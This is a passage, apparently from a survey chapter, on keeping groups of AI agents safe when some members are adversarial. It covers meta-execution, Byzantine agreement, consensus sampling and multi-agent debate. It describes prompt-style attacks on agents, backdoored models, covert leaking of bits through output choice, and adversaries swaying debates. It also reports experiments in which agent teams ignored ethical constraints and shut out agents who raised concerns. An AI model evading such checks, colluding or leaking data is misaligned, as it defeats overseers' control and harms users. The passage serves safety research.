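His second example is an unreasonably compelling argument, which would persuade the agent whether or not its conclusion is true. Splitting it into words doesn't help, because something eventually has to judge the argument. In meta-execution, copies of the agent would judge it more abstractly, by asking questions like "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and then reviewing the steps that led to the verdict. For instance, an email might persuade a payments agent to make an urgent transfer. A copy of the agent that sees only the summary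 "approved because the message claimed to come from the director" may notice that anyone could have made that claim.

However, an argument might remain persuasive at every level of review. The agent would find it convincing, find its own reasons for being convinced convincing, and so on. An attacker would then need to find only one such argument, no matter how many rounds of amplification were added. Christiano found it difficult to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as unreasonable.

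He also considered intuitions that people can't explain or break down any further. An attacker might arrange for a decision to depend on exactly the intuitions that are wrong. To limit the damage, the system could approach the decision in several ways, but whether that would be enough is an empirical question.

### Small steps that add up to an attack

Christiano later added a note to his proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

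One critic had argued that protecting each copy does not protect the whole system. Meta-execution can carry out any computation, given suitable copies. An input could therefore contain a program disguised as a document, with instructions such as "look up the next symbol", "replace it with the one in this table" and "move one place to the left". Each copy would do something harmless, but together they would run the attacker's program and return whatever output the attacker wanted.

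Attacks on ordinary software already work like this. In return-oriented programming, an attacker makes a program run fragments of its existing code in a harmful order. The objection doesn't prove that every useful version of meta-execution is vulnerable, since the copies might refuse to follow such instructions. But each copy sees so little that it may be unable to tell an attack from a normal request, so hiding the input could make the whole system less secure.

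Another objection is that breaking tasks into small pieces may make the system less competent. A translator has knowledge of the language that they can only use when reading a whole sentence. A copy that sees just the word "bank" can't tell whether it refers to money or a river, and may not realise that it needs to ask. The same could be true of judging what a user really wants. Small pieces may make the system too literal to be helpful, but a single large piece may contain a complete attack. Christiano accepted that the system would lose some abilities by working on small pieces, and hoped that it could relearn them from outside sources. The critic replied that this brings back the original problem, because those sources include people, whom the system could manipulate or misunderstand.

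Interest in the idea then faded. Someone later searched a forum where researchers had debated it and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years.

Christiano returned to bad inputs in 2024, when he and three colleagues analysed backdoor defence as a game. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish this game from their own setting. In the game, the attacker chooses the task and the backdoored model, but the input that the defender must classify is drawn at random, and the defender can inspect the model's internals. Christiano and his colleagues proved that defence is possible in some cases and not in others. One negative result uses cryptography to disguise how the model works, so even a defender who can read all its code may be unable to remove the backdoor efficiently.

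## When a limited number of members may do anything

Self-correction repairs a single agent that is right on most inputs. Other theorems concern groups in which most members are good and the rest may do anything, including lie and conspire. These theorems hold only if the number of bad members stays within a limit.

### Votes that include an adversary

Suppose three agents vote on yes-or-no questions. Two are honest, and each errs independently on 1% of questions. The third is an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer. The majority is wrong whenever either honest agent errs, which happens on 1.99% of questions. A user would do better to rely on one honest agent, but may not know which ones are honest. With four honest agents and one adversary, the majority is wrong only if at least two honest agents err, which happens on 0.06% of questions.

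In a panel of n voters with f adversaries, where n is odd, the majority is wrong if at least (n + 1)/2 − f honest voters err. If one honest error is enough, the panel is less reliable than a single honest voter. Voting can amplify reliability when at least two honest voters must err on the same question, because the small probabilities of their errors multiply. This takes at least 2f + 3 voters, and sometimes more. With ten adversaries and 13 honest voters who each err 1% of the time, the majority still fails on 0.7% of questions. Adding eight honest voters reduces that to about one in 20 million.

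In a very large panel, the majority is right if honest voters with the right answer make up more than half of all voters. The panel can therefore tolerate almost 49.5% adversaries if honest voters err 1% of the time, but only about 16.7% if they err 40% of the time.

These figures assume that the honest voters err independently and that the adversary can't influence them. Vaid's agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate cheat, so they would violate the second assumption.

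### Agreement without a trusted counter

Without a counter that everyone trusts, each member has to collect the votes itself, and a bad member can tell one colleague "yes" and another "no". The honest members may then count different votes and reach different decisions.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe this as a problem for generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

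1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

If the generals can solve this problem, they can also hold a vote. Each general takes a turn as commander and announces his own vote, so all the loyal generals end up with the same list of votes and can count it the same way.

Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, can't tolerate a single traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second says he received "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander may be loyal, so the first must obey and attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent them different orders, the first lieutenant sees the same messages, so he must still attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant, who did receive "retreat", must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

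Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor, so no method lets 3f generals tolerate f traitors. If such a method existed, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of a third of the larger group. A single traitor would then control at most f of the parts, so the method would guarantee agreement among the three generals, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. Accepting approximate agreement, such as attack times within ten minutes of each other, doesn't lower this number.

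Four generals can tolerate one traitor among them. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what it received, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each of the other two has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same result.

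With more traitors, the lieutenants have to repeat the whole procedure for every message they pass on. A single order takes 9 messages among four generals with one traitor, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three.

Signatures make the problem easier. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message, a commander who sends contradictory orders will be exposed when the lieutenants compare them. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, as long as they can tell when a message is missing.

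Computers on the internet often can't tell a missing message from a slow one. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why a system with this problem needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f bad ones, even with signatures. A group of n members can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the f bad members may never answer. But the silent members may just be slow, in which case f of the replies may come from bad members. The n − 2f honest replies must outnumber these, so n must be greater than 3f. A file system that Castro and Liskov built with this protection was only 3% slower than a standard one.

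With a trusted counter, a group needs only 2f + 1 members to tolerate f bad ones, as Schneider (1990) explains in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*. The other f + 1 members all produce the correct output and form a majority. Five members can therefore tolerate two bad ones, whereas a group without a counter would need seven. The counter could be ordinary software that sends every AI agent the same request and compares the replies.

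These designs require good members to be honest and to give identical outputs. Schneider's members all run the same program on the same requests in the same order, so they can't disagree unless one is faulty. Honest AI agents can disagree, because they sometimes err and many of their tasks have no single right answer. Suppose four agents agree on what each one voted, but one is a traitor and the other three each err independently 1% of the time. On 2.9% of questions exactly one honest agent errs, so the traitor can tie the vote by siding with it, and a default rule has to decide. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is less reassuring when honest agents are split over a difficult question that has a right answer.

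Voting also protects only the group's output. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty member may still leak information to an attacker. An AI agent with access to customer records could send them to a competitor while voting correctly every time.

### Circuits under attack

In von Neumann's circuits, gates fail at random. In the 1990s, the complexity theorists Anna Gál and Mario Szegedy studied circuits in which an adversary can corrupt a small fixed share of the gates in every layer. The adversary can in effect change some of the inputs by corrupting the gates that read them, so Gál and Szegedy required the circuit to compute only a "loose version" of a function, which has to be right only when small changes to the input would not change the answer. For example, a loose majority of 1,000 votes has to be right when the count is 700 to 300 but can be wrong when it is 501 to 499.

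*Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao, 2012) instead assumes that a faulty gate can only output one of its inputs. It shows how to protect any formula as long as the adversary corrupts less than one sixth of the gates on each path from an input to the output. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (2018) raises the limit to one fifth and proves that it can't go higher. The protection works because a faulty gate can't do harm when its inputs agree. An AI agent would fit the model if it could only choose between two drafts by other agents, but not if it could write its own.

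### How many can be bad at once

All of these results assume a limit on the number of bad members. Schneider defines a system as t fault tolerant if it works correctly whenever at most t components are faulty. He recommends choosing t using statistics on the components' reliability, and assumes that each failure affects only one processor. Castro and Liskov similarly assume that members fail independently. To make this plausible when someone is attacking the system, they suggest that members run different software and have different passwords and administrators.

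In a system of seven agents that tolerates two bad ones, the chance that three or more are bad is about one in 29,000 if each agent independently has a 1% chance of being bad. If all seven are copies of one model that has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance is one in 100, and adding more copies doesn't change it. A hidden backdoor would likewise be in every copy. Copies that behave well only until misbehaving benefits them may also all reach that point together.

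The limit applies to each decision separately, so different members can be bad on different inputs. A group of models from several suppliers, each with its own small set of bad inputs, could be safe even though no member is reliable on every input. However, the correlations that Kohli and Chen measured suggest that such models often fail on the same questions.

### Consensus sampling

Comparing outputs doesn't work well for images, essays or long programs, which rarely match exactly. Inspecting them may not help either, because an image can contain a secret message that is provably undetectable to anyone who sees only the image, and a program can contain a security flaw that is equally hard to find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead uses how likely each model was to produce the output.

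Their algorithm treats each of k models as a probability distribution over possible outputs. The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Nobody needs to know which models are the safe ones. Each round has three steps:

1. The system picks one of the k models at random, and that model generates an output.
2. Every model calculates the probability that it would have generated this output.
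3. The system accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If the system rejects the output, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, one good and one bad. Two safe models give the bad answer 1% of the time, and a third model always gives it. With s = 2, a randomly chosen model gives the bad answer 34% of the time. The two smallest probabilities for that answer are both 1%, so the system accepts it with probability 0.01/0.34, or about 3%. A round therefore ends with the bad answer 1% of the time. A randomly chosen model gives the good answer 66% of the time. The two smallest probabilities for that answer are 0% and 99%, which average 49.5%, so the system accepts it with probability 0.495/0.66, or 75%. A round therefore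 ends with the good answer 49.5% of the time and with no answer the remaining 49.5%.

| Maximum rounds (R) | No answer | Bad answer | Guaranteed limit on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 10% |

The guarantee in the last column is

chance of a bad output ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

where a model's risk is its probability of giving a bad output.

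The chance that a particular output is generated in a round is the average of the probabilities the k models give it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. An adversary can make a bad output come up more often by giving it a higher probability, but the chance of acceptance then falls in proportion. The s smallest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities that any s safe models give to the same output. Summing over all bad outputs shows that the chance of a single round producing one is at most the average risk of the safe models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average.

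The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define or recognise a bad one. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less often without a weaker worst-case guarantee, or give a stronger guarantee without abstaining more often.

For questions with only two answers, ordinary voting does about as well. If each of the three models in the example gave one answer, the majority would be wrong 1.99% of the time, and the vote would always produce an answer. Unlike voting, consensus sampling also works when no two answers match.

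The method lets a group inherit the safety of its safest members, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will be safer than they are. Unlike the theorems about voting, the guarantee holds even if the safe models have exactly the same flaws, so adding more safe models doesn't strengthen it. If their bad outputs differ, the rule may suppress some of those outputs, but the theorem doesn't rely on this.

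The safe models therefore have to be very safe already. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) said that today's models might have about a 5% chance of giving in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around their safety training. With ten rounds, the method would guarantee only that the risk is at most 50%, which is useless. If the chance were one in a million, the limit would be ten in a million. Kalai suggests using the method for harms that an aligned model would be extremely unlikely to cause, such as planting a security flaw. He had no answer to where the safe models would come from.

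The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. With a risk of one in a million per round and ten rounds per prompt, the upper limit on the total risk over 10,000 prompts is about 10%. A rule about single outputs also doesn't cover the harm an agent could do through a series of individually acceptable actions. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents as an open question.

Consensus sampling also limits how much a bad model can secretly communicate. At most, the model can choose which of R samples from the safe models the system releases, or whether it releases none. These R + 1 options can carry log₂(R + 1) bits of information. With three rounds (R = 3), a bad model can leak at most two bits per output, although it could still leak a long message over many outputs.

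### How often the system abstains

Let Z be the chance that a round ends with an accepted output, which was 50.5% in the example. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Kalai and colleagues relate this to the overlap Δ of the safe models. To calculate it, we take the smallest probability that any safe model gives to each possible output and add these numbers up. The overlap is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if some output is impossible for at least one of them in every case. If more than half of the models are safe,

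chance of no answer ≤ (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ

To see why, we rank the models by the probability they give to some output. At most k − s models can be above the s-th smallest probability. More than k − s models are safe, so at least one safe model is at or below it. The s-th smallest probability is therefore at least the smallest probability from a safe model, and the average of the s smallest probabilities is at least 1/s of that safe minimum. Summing this bound over all outputs gives Z ≥ Δ/s.

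If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing an answer 99% of the time would take 44 rounds, so the upper limit on the chance of a bad output would be 44 times the safe models' average risk.

The safety guarantee doesn't need a majority of safe models, but the limit on abstaining does. With s = 1 in the earlier example, the system would never give the good answer, because the bad model assigns it zero probability. Without that majority, an adversary can prevent all useful answers, but it can't force a harmful one.

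Even good models may overlap very little on long outputs. Suppose two models write equally well, but at each of 1,001 places where either of two words would work, one model picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks the second word 60% of the time. If these choices are independent, the overlap is about one in six billion, so the system would almost always abstain. Real models may overlap more because they tend to stick to a style once they have started it. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for short, tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

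Designers who want both safety and useful answers face a conflict. Copies of one model overlap completely, but they may all be bad. Using models from different developers makes a shared hidden flaw less likely, but may leave almost no overlap.

Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. A small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write the answer using short hints from larger models. The larger models could then check the answer's quality. Alternatively, the system could multiply every output's chance of acceptance by up to 1,024, which would make abstaining much rarer but would also raise the limit on bad outputs 1,024-fold.

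### Tests on images and medical advice

Kalai and colleagues tested the method with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources generated ordinary images and a third hid a made-up credit card number in its images. The third source's images looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them.

Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released one on the 30 prompts, though with so few prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

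The conditions were also unusually favourable. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the bad source assigned zero probability to every image except its own. The theory here predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and the results are consistent with these rates given the small sample. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a sanity check.

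Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, ran a harder test with language models. They fine-tuned copies of a small open model on either harmful or sound medical advice and combined them in groups of four. With s = 1 and up to 20 rounds, consensus sampling answered only one or two of 80 medical requests, whether the group contained one, two or three harmful models, and none of those answers was harmful. With s = 3 and one harmful model, it answered 78 of the 80 requests and gave one harmful answer. The system was therefore useful only when the user could correctly assume that three of the four models were safe.

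Narang and colleagues also compared the models at every token instead of waiting for a complete answer. One of their rules scores each possible next token by its third-highest probability among the four models, so three models must support a token for it to score highly. With one, two and three harmful models, this rule gave 1, 13 and 36 harmful answers out of 80. A stricter rule starts from the original model's predictions and changes them only where extra training moved all four models in the same direction. It answered every request and gave three or four harmful answers out of 80 with each group of models. This rule relies on the original model as a trusted fallback, which worked here because the original rarely gave harmful advice.

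The guarantee for complete outputs doesn't carry over to these rules. Suppose a system gives each token the smallest probability that any model assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If they add up to 0.99 before rescaling at each step, rescaling raises the risk by about 1% per token. Over 500 tokens, the upper limit on the probability of a bad output could grow to about 152 times the safest model's risk.

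The number of bad models can also be higher than it looks, because one supplier could pose as several, as Narang and colleagues warn. They did not test suppliers who know the rule and adapt their data to it.

### A version that always answers

*Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces, removes abstention. If all R rounds fail, the system shortlists up to s of the rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, and releases the output with the highest total. The limit on bad outputs becomes

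R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × (chance that the fallback gives a bad output)

The extra term is negligible if the models overlap well and there are many rounds. But if the overlap is tiny, as it can be for long outputs, the system will use the fallback almost every time, and the limit will be of little use in predicting the result.

The fallback can also favour a bad model, because it relies on the largest probabilities, which an adversary can inflate. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the bad model gives the bad answer a probability of 100%, while the good answer never gets more than 99%, so the fallback releases the bad answer whenever that answer is on the shortlist. With two rounds, the system gives a bad answer 23% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the original method.

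In the paper's simulations, the new version gave many more answers from both safe and unsafe models:

| | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| New version | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Original method, with collusion | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| New version, with collusion | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The new version looks better if we count only the cases in which the user gets an answer. Without collusion, the share of answers that came from unsafe models fell from 28% to 17%. But the number of such answers doubled, which matters more if a bad answer does far more harm than a missing one. The simulations also don't test the guarantee directly, because they counted every answer from an unsafe model as unsafe, even if a safe model could easily have given the same one.

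The paper also proposes a way for the system to learn from mistakes. When someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and stops consulting it on similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. However, the procedure depends on a trusted check that can recognise unsafe answers, which Kalai and colleagues had wanted to avoid needing.

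## Christiano's proposal: deliberation among copies of one agent

A vote may produce no majority when several agents each give a different good answer to an open-ended task. In October 2016, Christiano proposed letting the agents talk before they vote. His goal, which he called reliability amplification, was to turn an agent that usually behaves well into one that almost always does.

Christiano needed reliability amplification because capability amplification, the step in his plan that turns many fast, weak agents into a slower, stronger one, can also make failure more likely. An agent with a hard question hands parts of it to copies of itself and combines their answers. If it makes ten such calls, each with an independent 1% chance of going bad, and one bad call spoils the result, then the result is bad with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

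The plan then trains a fast agent to imitate the slow system and repeats both steps. If the imitator inherits the 9.6% failure rate, the second round fails 63% of the time and the third almost always. Even if the initial failure rate is one in a million, it reaches 63% after six rounds.

These figures, like the majority vote, rely on independence. If the ten calls always went bad together, the result would be bad only 1% of the time.

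### Drawing a bad policy from the bag

A policy is a rule for how an agent responds to what it observes. Christiano calls a distribution over policies ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some distribution over benign policies is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Roughly speaking, a new copy of the agent gets a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversary's policy with probability ε.

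The task is to use such a distribution to build another that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. Without the capability condition, an agent that refused every request could qualify. The system may run any number of copies but must respond within a time limit, such as a day.

This definition fits random lapses, one of the five readings of partial alignment. It is a harsh version of that reading, since a copy that lapses may be actively hostile. The definition excludes the bad-inputs reading, because a benign policy has to be benign on every input.

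### Three agents talk and vote

To make a single decision, Christiano's scheme starts three agents, lets them talk for a while and asks each to propose an action. The agents then hold an approval vote, in which each may approve as many proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three agents are aligned, the chosen action should be too. If two or more are bad, the scheme probably fails, but with ε at 1% this happens only 0.03% of the time. Exactly one agent is bad 2.9% of the time. Picking one of the three proposals at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, making the total failure rate about 1%, no better than a single agent's. Christiano hoped that aligned agents could recognise each other, or recognise good actions, better than chance.

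How much better depends on the voting rule. Let r be the probability that an aligned agent, comparing the other two proposals, prefers the good one. Suppose every agent approves its own proposal, and each aligned agent also approves the one it prefers. The bad proposal wins if both aligned agents misjudge, and ties for first place if only one does. It therefore wins with probability

(1 − r)² + r(1 − r) = 1 − r

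This is worse than a random pick unless r is above two thirds, because the bad agent never approves a rival. Now suppose each agent must vote for exactly one proposal other than its own. The bad agent then has to support one of the good proposals, and its own wins with probability

(1 − r)² + r(1 − r)/3

At r = 50% this equals one third, and any improvement in judgment lowers it. The table gives the total failure rate when ε is 1%.

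| Chance of preferring the good proposal (r) | Approval vote | Compulsory vote for another agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50% | 1.01% |
| 60% | 1.21% | 0.74% |
| 80% | 0.62% | 0.30% |
| 100% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With the second rule, any advantage over chance is enough, as Christiano hoped, provided the two aligned agents make errors independently. If the bad agent's argument always persuades either both of them or neither, r must again exceed two thirds.

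### Whether the conversation helps

The scheme would work best if talking improved the aligned agents' judgment. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that talking does not improve judgment in a simple model. In this model, each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds the answers it saw to its tallies.

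Suppose five agents each start with a tally of six for the right answer and four for the wrong one. On average, three of the five give the right answer, so the expected new tally is nine to six, which is still 60%. An agent's belief may rise or fall in a particular conversation, but its expected value never changes, which makes it a martingale.

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on seven sets of questions. A single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, and a majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. When every agent read all the others' answers before the vote, accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds of discussion and 70.5% after five. Freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was correct raised accuracy to 82.9% after five rounds, but this requires an answer key. Two substitutes that steered agents towards the majority's answer did better than ordinary discussion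 but no better than the plain vote.

Anything that biases the process towards the truth raises the expected belief in the right answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, in which each agent assesses the discussion for itself, and shows that belief in the right answer grows if training makes these critiques favour the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same effect by giving more weight to confident answers, provided confidence correlates with correctness. These results are the closest formal counterpart to Christiano's "better than chance", but they assume that all the agents are sincere. A bad agent could claim high confidence to gain more weight.

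A bad agent also biases the unmodified process toward the wrong answer. Suppose two aligned agents each start with a tally of six to four in favor of the right answer, and a third agent always gives the same wrong answer. The right answer's expected share falls from 60% to 55% after one round and to 34% after sixteen.

In a similar experiment, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten copies of a model discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, and after each round asked the benign agents privately for their answers. With no adversary, 0.6% of the benign agents held the false answer at the end. With one adversary repeating it, an average of 44.8% did across six models. A benign agent alone with the adversary did only slightly worse, so the other eight benign agents offered little protection. In groups with three adversaries, agents that privately knew the truth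 rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. Agents held the false answer far more often than they endorsed it, so anyone reading the conversation would have underestimated the damage.

Huang and colleagues did not warn the benign agents or ask them to check each other's claims, as a designer using Christiano's scheme would. Groups with a good majority did better in other experiments. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that most models resisted one or two adversaries among five peers, and their accuracy collapsed only when there were three. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents who started in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. Two aligned agents that already agree may therefore be fairly safe from a third. The danger is greater when they start with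 different proposals or no firm view.

### Agreeing on one of many good plans

Most agents have to make a series of decisions, and voting on each one separately can fail even if every vote goes well. Suppose three agents are organising a conference. One has a small university workshop in mind, and another has a large hotel event in mind. If the group votes to book the hotel, it is committed to a plan that only one agent has worked out. If that agent later turns out to be bad, the other two can't take over.

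Christiano therefore required the agents to develop a shared version of whatever private plans and notes one of them would have used, so that any of them could continue the work. It would also be enough for each pair of agents to share these plans and notes, as long as the third agent could arbitrate if the two later disagreed.

A single decision can raise the same problem. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't agree with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the error rate can't fall below 1%. Consensus sampling has a related difficulty when safe models overlap very little. Christiano acknowledged that reliability amplification, if formalised exactly as he had stated it, would be impossible without an extra assumption about agreement.

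Even simple agreement can be difficult for language models. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Any agent's starting number was acceptable, and no agent had a reason to prefer its own. Without adversaries, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. In runs with adversaries, the adversaries mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number.

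The models were small, and a fixed rule such as "adopt the lowest starting number" would have settled the honest games at once. Such a rule is harder to write for merging three conference plans. The experiment also suggests that warning agents about adversaries can make agreement less likely. Qwen3-14B reached agreement in 75.4% of runs when the instructions didn't mention possible adversaries and in 59.1% when they did, although none were present.

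Christiano named two further conditions. One is that the agents have roughly balanced abilities, since a hostile superintelligence would probably dominate a discussion with two friendly humans. Even if it couldn't get its own proposal adopted, it could steer the group towards whichever of the humans' proposals had a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Christiano's definition of ε-closeness doesn't limit how capable the bad policy is, so balanced abilities have to be a separate assumption.

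The agents also need enough time. Arguing and criticising leaves them less time to work on the task, and Christiano wasn't sure the system could make up for this.

### Alternating the two kinds of amplification

Each kind of amplification partly undoes the other. Suppose a capability step adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a reliability step costs Δ in capability and divides the failure rate by R. To cancel the extra failures from one capability step takes log R′/log R reliability steps. The system makes progress if these cost less than the capability step gained, which gives Christiano's condition:

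Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

If a capability step multiplies failures by ten and a reliability step halves them, it takes about 3.3 reliability steps to offset each capability step. For a net gain, a capability step must therefore add more than 3.3 times as much capability as one reliability step removes.

In Christiano's best case, a reliability step reduces the failure rate from ε to a multiple of ε². If two aligned agents always overrule a bad one, only groups with at least two bad members fail, and the failure rate is about 3ε². Alternating capability and reliability steps is then almost certain to work if ε starts small enough. For example, if it takes three capability steps to regain the capability lost in one reliability step, those three steps multiply the failure rate by 1,000. One reliability step then brings the rate below its starting value if ε began below about one in three million.

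Christiano thought a constant-factor gain was more likely, because aligned agents will sometimes fail to agree or to spot a bad proposal. If a lone bad agent wins with a fixed probability q, the failure rate falls only from ε to about 3qε. With q at 10%, each step divides the failure rate by a little over three, however small ε already is. He thought his condition was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". The training procedure and the people who supervise the system also have their own failure rates, which limit how far ε can fall.

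### Why would the failures be random?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that if an agent is very likely to fail on some questions, the scheme makes it even more likely to fail on them. He recognised that Christiano had assigned such questions to security amplification. Shah concluded that reliability amplification must be about an agent becoming incorrigible, meaning that it no longer accepts correction, because of its motivation and regardless of the input. But he found it hard to see how this could happen, since some inputs would surely be more likely than others to make an agent incorrigible. He also asked why any probability of failure would remain if Christiano planned to give each agent only inputs too small to make it incorrigible.

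Another reader objected that three identical agents can't usefully check each other. Christiano agreed that the method relies on independence, and pointed to his requirement that a benign policy be benign on all inputs. He made the assumption explicit but didn't explain where the randomness comes from.

Training is one possible source of failure, since one run in a hundred might produce a bad model. Every copy of that model would be bad, so the designer would have to train three models separately to get three independent draws. The chance of failure also wouldn't compound over ten calls to a single model, which removes much of the original reason for reliability amplification.

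A language model's random choice of words is a better fit because it differs from run to run. But Chen's repeated samples from one model mostly failed on the same questions. If deliberate misbehaviour follows a similar pattern, Christiano's definition covers only the smaller part of the problem.

### Aligned parts and misaligned wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the research institute MIRI, objected to the larger plan, arguing that a system can be misaligned even if every part of it is aligned. If many good people each carry out one small step of a computer program by hand, and none of them understands what the program does, their goodness has no effect on its result. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules.

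Yudkowsky gave the example of agents that each live for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and asked whether a large group of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He argued that if they did it by running a process that none of them understood, they couldn't tell whether that process was using the method for good or ill. He also expected that a powerful system trained to win their approval would find ways to manipulate them.

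Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He aimed to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing misaligned optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can together carry out misaligned optimisation. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces that remain understandable, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

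A later critic complained that this assumed away adversarial pressure. Christiano answered that removing such pressure was a goal and listed several ways it could arise, including ideas that spread among the agents because they are good at spreading.

Reliability amplification reduces the chance that a bad copy determines the outcome. If Yudkowsky is right, this solves the wrong part of the problem, because the failures he describes occur when none of the copies is bad.

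In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams built from the same model 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. In the consulting tasks, human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

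Transcripts showed agents with narrow assignments ignoring ethical constraints that a single agent would have considered. When some agents raised concerns, the others stopped emailing them. This resembles what Yudkowsky described, though these agents could have understood the whole task if someone had shown it to them.

The effect isn't universal. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and a medical task, but remained in a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that experiments of this type also don't establish that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned. They are better evidence that good behaviour can get lost when agents divide up work than that perfectly aligned agents would form a bad system.

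### Proofs and tests since 2016

Nobody appears to have proved a version of Christiano's scheme that includes both a hostile agent and many acceptable answers. Existing theorems cover parts of it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that voting at every step, as MAKER does, can keep a long chain of calls reliable. The correct answer at each step must be more likely than any particular wrong one by at least γ. With n steps and at most A possible wrong answers per step, the whole chain fails with probability at most δ if each step uses this many samples:

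(2/γ²) ln(An/δ)

For 1,000 steps, nine possible wrong answers, γ = 0.1 and δ = 1%, that is about 2,740 samples per step. The result prevents failures from compounding, but it assumes one correct answer that is always the most likely. That assumption fails in Christiano's example, where there are 99 good answers and none has a lead.

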